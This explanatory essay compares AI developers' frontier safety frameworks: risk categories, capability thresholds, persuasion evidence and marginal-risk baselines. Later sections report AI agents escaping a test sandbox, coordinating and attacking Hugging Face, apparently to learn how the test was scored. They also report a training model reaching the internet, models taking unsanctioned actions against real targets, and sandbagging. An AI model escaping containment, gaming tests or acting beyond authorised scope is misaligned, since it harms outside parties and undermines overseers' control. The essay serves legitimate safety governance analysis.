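According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind begins with a wider search, drawing on its own lists of risks, its staff's expertise and outside research, and then decides which risks could be severe. It has settled on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment. For each area, it writes specific scenarios and defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum abilities a model would need in them. For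 example, if an attacker in one scenario could buy the equipment and follow most of the instructions but could not get past one difficult step, the level would describe help with that step, and the model's general knowledge of biology would matter much less.

The company also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It decides whether an updated model needs a full assessment by looking at general benchmarks, and it may also run lighter versions of its specialised tests. This also reserves the most demanding work for the cases that need it.

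In September 2025, Google DeepMind sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026, it added "Tracked Capability Levels" for less extreme risks that could appear at lower ability levels. Such levels let a developer set a threshold for a risk without applying its strictest measures. But so far, Google DeepMind has added them only in areas already on its list, namely CBRN weapons and machine-learning research with misalignment.

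Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have less freedom to choose which harms to test for. The code names four types of systemic risk, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists as cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI follows the same list in its legal document. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example that developers could adapt, describes systemic risk about as broadly as the AI Act does. The four named types are therefore best read as a minimum.

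The table compares the lists. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The table shows risk areas for Google DeepMind and the EU code.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without humans | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2: substitutes for scarce expertise in developing novel weapons | Help with developing, preparing or carrying out a CBRN attack | CBRN |
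| Cyber | High: automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful weaknesses. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without humans, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold | Help with developing, preparing or carrying out a cyberattack | Cyber offence |
| AI research automation | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Speeds up AI research to potentially destabilising levels | No separate entry |
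| Misaligned models | No tracked category | Systems with extensive access that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so greatly raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Stealth and awareness of its own situation (a Tracked Capability Level) | Loss of control |

The blank for misaligned models in OpenAI's column is a little misleading, because OpenAI studies several related abilities as "research categories", areas that might lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI also requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches "High" or "Critical" in any tracked category.

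OpenAI and Anthropic both define their thresholds for research automation partly by comparing models with their own staff. The companies can observe how a model affects their own work, but outsiders can do little to check what the companies report.

### Why biology comes first

Within these short lists, developers give particular weight to biology. Anthropic used to speak of CBRN weapons but now focuses its analysis on chemical and biological ones, because knowledge can speed up work on these much more than work on nuclear or radiological weapons, where the main obstacle is getting the materials.

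One argument for prioritizing biological weapons over chemical ones is that their harm can spread further. To cause a catastrophe with chemical weapons, attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to catch them. A pathogen with pandemic potential could spread around the world from a single release.

A large enough possible death toll can outweigh a low probability. As an invented example, one attempt a year with a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million people gives 10,000 expected deaths a year, the same as a hundred successful attacks a year that each kill 100 people. Society could see the smaller attacks and respond to them, but it might have no warning of the large one. Anthropic also points to the lack of early warning signs, and adds that robust defences against these weapons are hard to build.

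OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones, and it treats the results as indicators for both. This saves work, but skill in biology is only indirect evidence of skill in chemistry. If a future model were unusually good at chemistry, the biological tests might not reveal it.

The argument for putting biology first is stronger on severity than on likelihood. Anthropic acknowledges that the methods for estimating how much AI raises the chance of an attack are still very uncertain, but argues that even a modest increase would deserve high priority because so many people could die. That seems reasonable if the increase is real.

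### Two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for attackers with little training and another for well-funded teams. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, calls these CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological".

In Anthropic's policy, the CB-1 threshold covers attackers like the graduate in the earlier example. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

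CB-2 concerns weapons that nobody has made before. To develop such a weapon, a group with a few million dollars and several recent PhD graduates from leading universities would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace that specialist from design to deployment and the weapon could cause harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19.

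In the expected-harm formula, a model at CB-1 mainly increases the number of people who could succeed, while a model at CB-2 could increase the harm from each success. For CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For CB-2, even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to reliably bypass a developer's safeguards or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

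Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 this year. In February, it described the potential damage as "far beyond" that of COVID-19, so the July wording sets a lower bar for harm. But it seems to require a more capable model. According to *CB Threat Models*, the earlier threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" a team, and a model can do that without being able to replace a leading specialist. It is hard to tell whether the new threshold is stricter overall.

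A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology and chemistry by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI's example is a new agent comparable to those in the most dangerous class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model that greatly helped experts but could not replace one might therefore reach "Critical" without reaching CB-2.

### The missing cyber row

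OpenAI tracks hacking ability for two main reasons. First, a model that automates attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Second, a model that can also act on its own for long periods might break out of the restricted environment it runs in, and OpenAI could then lose the ability to track every other risk.

The threshold table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks, and Anthropic gives no reason there beyond its general aim of staying focused. It comes closest to a specific reason in the February report, where it justifies its focus on chemical and biological weapons partly by saying that people can defend against cyberattacks in ways they cannot against these weapons.

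The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, interprets the argument as saying that cyber risk is "insufficiently catastrophic on its own". This interpretation fits Anthropic's current definition of catastrophe. Companies can usually repair their software and restore their data after an attack. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage, so a cyberattack can qualify more easily under it.

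Leaving out cyber risk became harder to defend in the summer of 2026. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs models took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. As ai.rud.is reports, most of those actions came from Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" mainly because of them. The same commentary finds that cyber risk drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else, although the report has no chapter on it. thezvi accepts that there is an argument for leaving cyber out but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice.

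In a June 2026 proposal for regulation, Anthropic (2026) listed offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk that the law should require developers to test for, alongside biological weapons and loss of control. The company also tests its own models' hacking ability, and it held Mythos 5 back from general release because of that ability. But its policy contains no cyber threshold, so outsiders can't tell in advance from the policy which test result should lead Anthropic to restrict its next model.

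### Does "measurable" favour the harms that are easiest to test?

Four of OpenAI's criteria describe the harm, but "measurable" describes the tests that OpenAI has or could build. A harm could be plausible, severe, new and irreversible and still not get a threshold because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI would then have no advance commitment to withhold a model that could cause it. Critics can reasonably worry that developers look for the harms they can best measure.

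The frameworks give some grounds for this worry. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons off its tracked list partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It has also moved autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to its research categories because the threat model is not mature enough.

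Developers have a fairly good reason to limit the list to harms they can measure, because a threshold is useful only if a company can tell when a model has reached it. If OpenAI promised to stop at a level it couldn't measure, it would either ignore the promise or argue about it at every release. Being measurable isn't enough to put a harm on the list, though. Fraud is much easier to measure than help with a biological weapon, but it isn't on OpenAI's list. Anthropic started with AI research partly because current models are probably strongest there, and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

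Developers can also work on a harm before they can measure it well. OpenAI has research categories for such harms, and its planned response for autonomous replication is to make it a tracked category. Google DeepMind added a critical level for manipulation after researching how to evaluate it, which suggests that developers can add harms to the list as tests improve.

Biology is one of the hardest areas for developers to test. Anthropic has to use safer tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and it says that strong results on them are hard to translate into an estimate of how much the model would help someone through a real project lasting months. If developers chose harms because they were easy to test, they probably would not have started with biology.

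How easily a harm can be measured therefore probably has little effect on whether biology is on the list, and more effect on which less-understood harms are added. It also affects what developers test within each category. OpenAI, for example, uses biological tests to judge chemical risk, and Anthropic uses AI research to represent research in general. The developers' answer is weakest for a grave harm that stays hard to measure for years, because a model could become able to cause it before anyone had set a threshold.

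## The case that the list leaves out too much

OpenAI's three tracked categories cover only a few of the harms that researchers have attributed to AI. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how few. It uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 types, and checks which types OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits the company to examine.

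One paper found that, of 24 types of risk, OpenAI plans to evaluate some of the risks in three and do research on some of those in three more. OpenAI's framework neither calls for nor rules out evaluating the other 18, which include fraud, disinformation and loss of privacy. One of the three evaluated types combines cyberattacks with weapons of all kinds, but the framework has no tests or research for autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

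The count is accurate, but it is a poor measure of how much danger OpenAI is ignoring. The 24 types differ enormously in seriousness, and some, such as unequal performance across groups, are unlikely to cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI also runs tests outside the framework, and Coggins and colleagues list more than a dozen for the models o3 and o4-mini, including tests for bias, hallucination and deception. But the framework sets no thresholds for these tests that would require OpenAI to add protections.

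The paper makes a more serious objection to OpenAI's five criteria. They require a harm to be measurable, new and immediate, but a harm can be severe without being any of these, so the list will leave out some severe harms. Coggins and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's chief executive can make decisions without the company's Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse those decisions, but the framework doesn't strictly guarantee an evaluation even for the three tracked categories.

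### Manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion risks until April 2025 and rated its o1 model "medium" for them. When it dropped the category, OpenAI said that these risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for laws on labelling the origin of AI content. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the revised framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, expressing concerns.

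By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. OpenAI's legal document of 2026 covers manipulation again, but in much less detail than the other risks. For each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It does neither for manipulation.

Critics worry that a model that argues better than any human could win elections for whoever controls it, or talk its overseers into a bad decision. There is now good evidence on whether AI can argue better than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British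 policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI. Conversations typically took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers then coached 43 of them with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

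| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 points |
| AI without those limits | about 13 points |

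The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

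These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

The study shows that developers can measure persuasion, at least in text. It doesn't show that persuasion can cause severe harm, and doubt about that was OpenAI's main reason for dropping it. If a campaign got 5% of voters (an invented figure) to have one of these conversations, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.65 points at first, with about 0.1 points remaining after ten months. The initial shift could matter in a very close election held the next day, but the effect depends heavily on how many people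 the campaign can reach, which a test before release can't establish. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about reach, and add that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is fairly reasonable for mass persuasion campaigns run through its own service. It is less convincing when a model needs to persuade only a few people, such as the staff who decide whether to shut it down, because there may be no large campaign to notice. Monitoring also doesn't help if the weights are public and people run the model on their own computers.

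If a developer set a threshold at "more persuasive than human experts", several current models would already have crossed it in text conversations. It isn't clear what the developer should then do, since the same ability helps charities raise money.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked nuclear and radiological weapons together with chemical and biological ones. The 2025 version made them a research category. OpenAI gives two reasons. First, basic information about bomb design is public, but much of the information needed to build a working weapon is classified, so nobody can study the risk fully without access to it. Second, a builder needs fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) and specialised equipment, both of which are very hard to get.

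The second reason is consistent with an estimate of expected harm. A small terrorist group's lack of uranium is probably a far greater obstacle than its lack of any knowledge a chatbot could provide.

The difficulty of getting nuclear material is a much weaker reason to leave out nuclear weapons when a government already has the material and wants to build a weapon in secret. A model might save that government's engineers months of work. OpenAI recognises this kind of risk, since its research category includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". A nuclear weapon could also kill more people than almost anything else on developers' lists, so it is odd for a policy about the gravest harms to have no nuclear threshold.

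Neither reason works well for radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, needs no fissile material and no secret warhead design. OpenAI's better argument for giving these weapons less attention is that it expects nuclear weapons to do substantially more harm. A dirty bomb would probably kill far fewer people than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires, although cleaning up a city centre could plausibly cost over $1 billion, the property damage threshold in California's definition.

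OpenAI does test whether its models refuse dangerous questions about these weapons. A good result shows that a model refuses the questions tested, but not what a user would get from it after finding a jailbreak. OpenAI's legal document includes nuclear and radiological attacks in its description of CBRN risk, but the two higher tiers refer only to biological and chemical threats.

Governments could do the missing tests, because they employ scientists who are cleared to see the classified information. OpenAI says it will work with US national security bodies on how to assess the risk. Anthropic has already worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, to examine its models. Outsiders might learn only whether a model passed, since the questions and answers would be secret, but that would still be more than the public knows about OpenAI's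 models now.

### Harm that builds up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks from AI. A decisive risk leads to one sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a very capable system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that gradually weaken a society, until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse. Developers' lists mostly cover decisive risks, or at least single attacks.

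Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Anthropic can observe test scores, and it uses them to estimate something it can't observe, the risk of a catastrophe. She identified six problems with this, three of which bear directly on what the list leaves out:

- Anthropic assessed models one at a time. An attacker could combine several models that are each safe alone, or automation in many parts of society could add up to a catastrophe that no single system would cause.
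- The policy counted only devastation "directly caused" by a model. This left out indirect causes, such as an arms race between countries over AI, or misinformation that slowly destroys trust in democratic institutions.
- Nobody had justified the numbers. A company could argue for a higher death threshold in order to put its own model in a lower risk class.

Anthropic's current definition doesn't include the numbers or the word "directly", so it could cover an accumulative catastrophe. But the company's thresholds still mostly describe what an individual model can do.

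Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators of how models interact and tools for tracing long chains of causes, but acknowledges that the results might not carry over to the real world. This uncertainty is the main difficulty with adding accumulative risks to a list of tests. If trust in elections falls over ten years, social media, politicians and a dozen AI companies may all have contributed. A developer would have no good way to decide which of its models to withhold, or to show that withholding one had helped. Laws that apply to all the companies seem better suited to such harms.

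Harm to users' mental health is easier to connect to a particular product. Coggins and colleagues cite news reports of deaths allegedly linked to chatbots, including a teenager's suicide, after which OpenAI announced parental controls. If a hypothetical chatbot with 500 million users raised each user's yearly risk of suicide by 1 in 100,000, it would cause 5,000 deaths a year, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The increase would be hard to detect because the deaths would not occur in a single event and the worldwide suicide rate is already about 9 in 100,000 a year.

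OpenAI could reply that this harm doesn't meet its last criterion, since the company can change a model once the first cases come to light. That reply holds only if someone is looking for the cases and can recognise the pattern. Outside the framework, OpenAI does study how its models affect emotional well-being. But critics can fairly ask why the framework sets no level at which OpenAI must act on a harm that might kill thousands of people.

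Cohere, which sells models to businesses, and the chipmaker NVIDIA pay more attention to where customers will use a model. Their policies cover some ordinary harms, such as unlawful discrimination, that the largest developers leave out of their catastrophic-risk frameworks. This approach suits a model that screens job applications, because the developer can test it on that task. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people use as a tutor, a programmer and a confidant. It would also do little about accumulative risks that arise from many uses at once.

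### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

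The attack showed that a model can do harm before its developer decides whether to release it, though it didn't come close to a catastrophe under any of the company or legal definitions. No customer misused a model, and the agents were not working for an outside attacker.

A list that covered only misuse by customers would have missed this threat. OpenAI's 2025 framework is somewhat broader, since one of its reasons for tracking hacking ability is that a model might escape from a sandbox. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but called the planned safeguards inadequate.

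OpenAI had therefore described roughly the right danger, but its rules for when to apply safeguards left a gap. At the "High" level for hacking, the framework requires protection against misalignment only before "large-scale internal deployment", and a test probably would not count as deployment. OpenAI's legal document has a similar gap, because it covers models used inside the company only "in some cases".

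Testing can also be more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI tests model versions that rarely refuse requests, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The company was looking for dangerous hacking ability while fewer protections were in place.

OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the attack and the early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

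OpenAI also expanded its monitoring to cover all such training runs, evaluations, and staff use of its coding agents. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

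This is encouraging, but a replay is a fairly weak test because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the system. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the model had already got out. When OpenAI later had its own agents look for weaknesses in its containment, they found new paths to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines.

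California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run.

### Would a longer list thin out the testing?

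Developers argue that testing for each additional harm takes time and experts away from the harms that matter most. This is a strong argument against testing all 24 types of harm in the MIT catalogue as thoroughly as biological weapons. It is weaker against the additions that critics want, because testing for those would mostly need different experts.

Testing for persuasion and nuclear risks wouldn't require a developer to take its biologists off their current work. The persuasion experiments were expensive, running for about seven months with 295 human persuaders, but they needed debaters, canvassers and survey participants rather than virologists. A government institute also did much of the work. Nuclear tests would similarly depend on government scientists with security clearance. The developer would still have to provide access to its models and respond to the results.

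Safeguards during training compete more directly with a developer's other work. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. The extra computing power could otherwise go towards training or further tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, the monitoring seems worthwhile, since a developer can't safely test a model for hacking if the model can hack its way out of the test.

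Developers also don't need to give every harm a threshold that can stop a release. OpenAI has research categories for harms without such thresholds, but persuasion isn't one of them. Adding persuasion would commit OpenAI to developing threat models and better tests, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible, without obliging it to hold back any model. That seems unlikely to weaken the testing for biological weapons.

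## Which baseline a model's added risk is measured against

A developer usually wants to know how much risk its model adds, which depends on what it compares the model with. This comparison point is the baseline. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at the baseline. Absolute risk is the total, including any risk that would exist without the model.

Suppose that attacks by people like the graduate who wants to make a biological weapon would cause 200 expected deaths a year once a new model is available. The figures are again invented. The table shows how many of those deaths the model adds under each of four baselines.

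| Baseline | Where it appears | Expected deaths a year without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet and other sources, without general-purpose AI | California's SB 53, in its exclusion for available information | 100 | 100 |
| Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry | 105 | 95 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | 120 | 80 |
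| Rivals' current models | Clauses in several companies' policies | 190 | 10 |

The same model doubles the risk in the first row and raises it by about 5% in the last. A company's claim that its model adds little risk is therefore hard to interpret unless the company names the baseline.

A single company may use several baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, but it measures a model's effect on AI research against what its own researchers could do in 2024. For the lowest tier of weapons risk in OpenAI's legal document, the baseline is search engines. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 only as an example of a baseline, in a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, and its threshold for known weapons doesn't specify one. Developers also compare models with human experts or with their own previous model. As *Open Problems in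 Frontier AI Risk Management* points out, companies have no shared baseline, so readers can't safely compare one company's claim of low added risk with another's.

### The case for measuring what a model adds

The best-known argument for measuring marginal risk comes from a dispute over whether developers should publish their models' weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues observed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics and defenders of open models often failed to address each other's arguments. One study had found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. But such information was also available on the internet, so the finding didn't show that the models had made an attack more likely.

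Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims a model is dangerous should work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
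6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed every step. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an added risk.

The method doesn't always favour the developer. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open model to depict a specific person and run it on a phone. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used similar tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. In the second case, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024 but is much less safe now that OpenAI has placed a model at its "Critical" level for hacking.

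Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can estimate their absolute probability well. An uplift study avoids that problem because it only has to measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

Kapoor and colleagues did not claim that marginal risk is enough to decide whether to release a model. Their framework provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't specify which baseline to use. Comparing an open model with the internet may lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with the same model offered only through the developer's own servers.

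### Meta's stricter test

Meta's framework of February 2025 set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's definition of the "critical" level, which a model reaches only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

This test is attractive because it makes a developer identify what its own model contributes, and the developer doesn't have to withhold a model over help that attackers could easily get elsewhere. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria for choosing which harms to track. But OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes frontier AI from the baseline, whereas Meta's wording seems to include other companies' models.

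That difference matters a lot once two companies have similar models. Suppose either model could guide a novice through an attack and nothing else could. Removing either model alone would not prevent the attack, because the novice could use the other. Read literally, Meta's test would put neither model at the critical level, even though the novice could not carry out the attack without one of them.

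Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, describe a similar problem in law. A man works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the man would have fallen ill even if he had never worked at that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

Meta's test is also all-or-nothing. A model that doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2% would greatly increase expected harm, but nobody could say that a particular attack would not have happened without the model. It is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and a more generous reading might avoid some of these problems.

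### Ten small steps

A baseline that includes current AI models changes every time somebody releases a better one. For example, expected deaths from some kind of attack might start at 100 a year, with each new release raising the risk by 10% over the previous one.

| Release | Expected deaths a year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
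| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| Eighth | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| Tenth | 259 | 10% | 159% |

If each release adds 10% to the existing risk, then after ten releases the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times what it was. All ten would pass under a company rule that allowed any release adding less than 15% to the existing risk. A rule that forbade more than doubling the risk from its starting point would stop the eighth. Five developers that each released two models a year would together reach ten releases in twelve months.

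A model's added risk can be measured against a "pre-AI" baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, or a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they mean. It warns that, with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it reaches that level.

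Real risk won't grow by 10% with every model, because some models will add none and better vaccines or software security could lower the total. But a company that compares each new model only with the previous one won't notice whether the total has risen or fallen.

A fixed baseline gets harder to recreate as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and laboratory software. Once one model has clearly passed it, most later models will too, so a developer can learn little from the comparison about whether withholding the next one would protect anybody. The developer needs the fixed baseline to see how far the risk has risen and a current baseline to see what its own decision would change.

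### When a rival releases first

Several companies' policies allow for the possibility that a competitor will release a dangerous model with weak protections. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implied comparisons with other companies' models in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's and Amazon's comparisons are the mildest. Microsoft compares its models with existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon compares its models with existing tools such as internet search, and those tools may or may not include other models.

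OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. Fortune reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI said that the *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the clause, "remains the foundation" of its approach, but it has since begun to rewrite the framework.

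The conditions are sensible, but "more protective" is an easy standard to meet if the rival has almost no protections. Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less conspicuously, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other things, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to that judgment.

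Readers disagree about how much Google DeepMind's policy depends on what competitors do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's score because it interpreted the September 2025 version as letting a small increase in risk relative to competitors justify a release. Williams and colleagues noticed that the same version dropped a statement that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The clearest passage they quote from the new version lets Google DeepMind relax its protection of model weights if comparable public models have weaker security.

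### Would the total risk stay the same?

Companies justify these clauses by arguing that once a dangerous model is available, protecting a second one achieves little. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. Their objection is that a company would have to establish three things, each of them difficult:

- The rival's model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could not yet say whether its own Claude Opus 4 had definitely done so, and it would know much less about somebody else's model.
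- The rival's protections are weaker. Companies keep some protections secret, and outsiders can't see all of them by talking to the model.
- Relaxing the company's own protections would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

For deliberate misuse, the last claim holds only if attackers know that the rival's model can help them and can easily switch to it. A terrorist who has never heard of an obscure model with no safeguards may well try a famous chatbot, and will get further if its developer has relaxed its filters. The claim also requires that using both models together helps an attacker no more than using them separately. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, since one model may be strong where the other is weak.

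The claim that a model adds little risk if similar models are already available is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm additional people. The claim is weaker still for models that might escape human control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

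A company that relaxes its protections also changes the baseline for everyone else, because rivals can cite its model as a reason to lower their own standards. The least careful company then sets the industry's standard. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom" and distinguish it from the slower accumulation of small increases in risk. They point out that comparisons with competitors are unusual in other industries. An airline, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had more passenger deaths. European transport regulators do use a relative test, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

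### Anthropic's rule for using the argument

Anthropic's policy has gradually come to depend more on what its competitors do. In 2023, it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise strong future protections and reserve the right to weaken them. Since the February 2026 rewrite, it promises less for the future, and will do more if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite did not lower the protections Anthropic already had.

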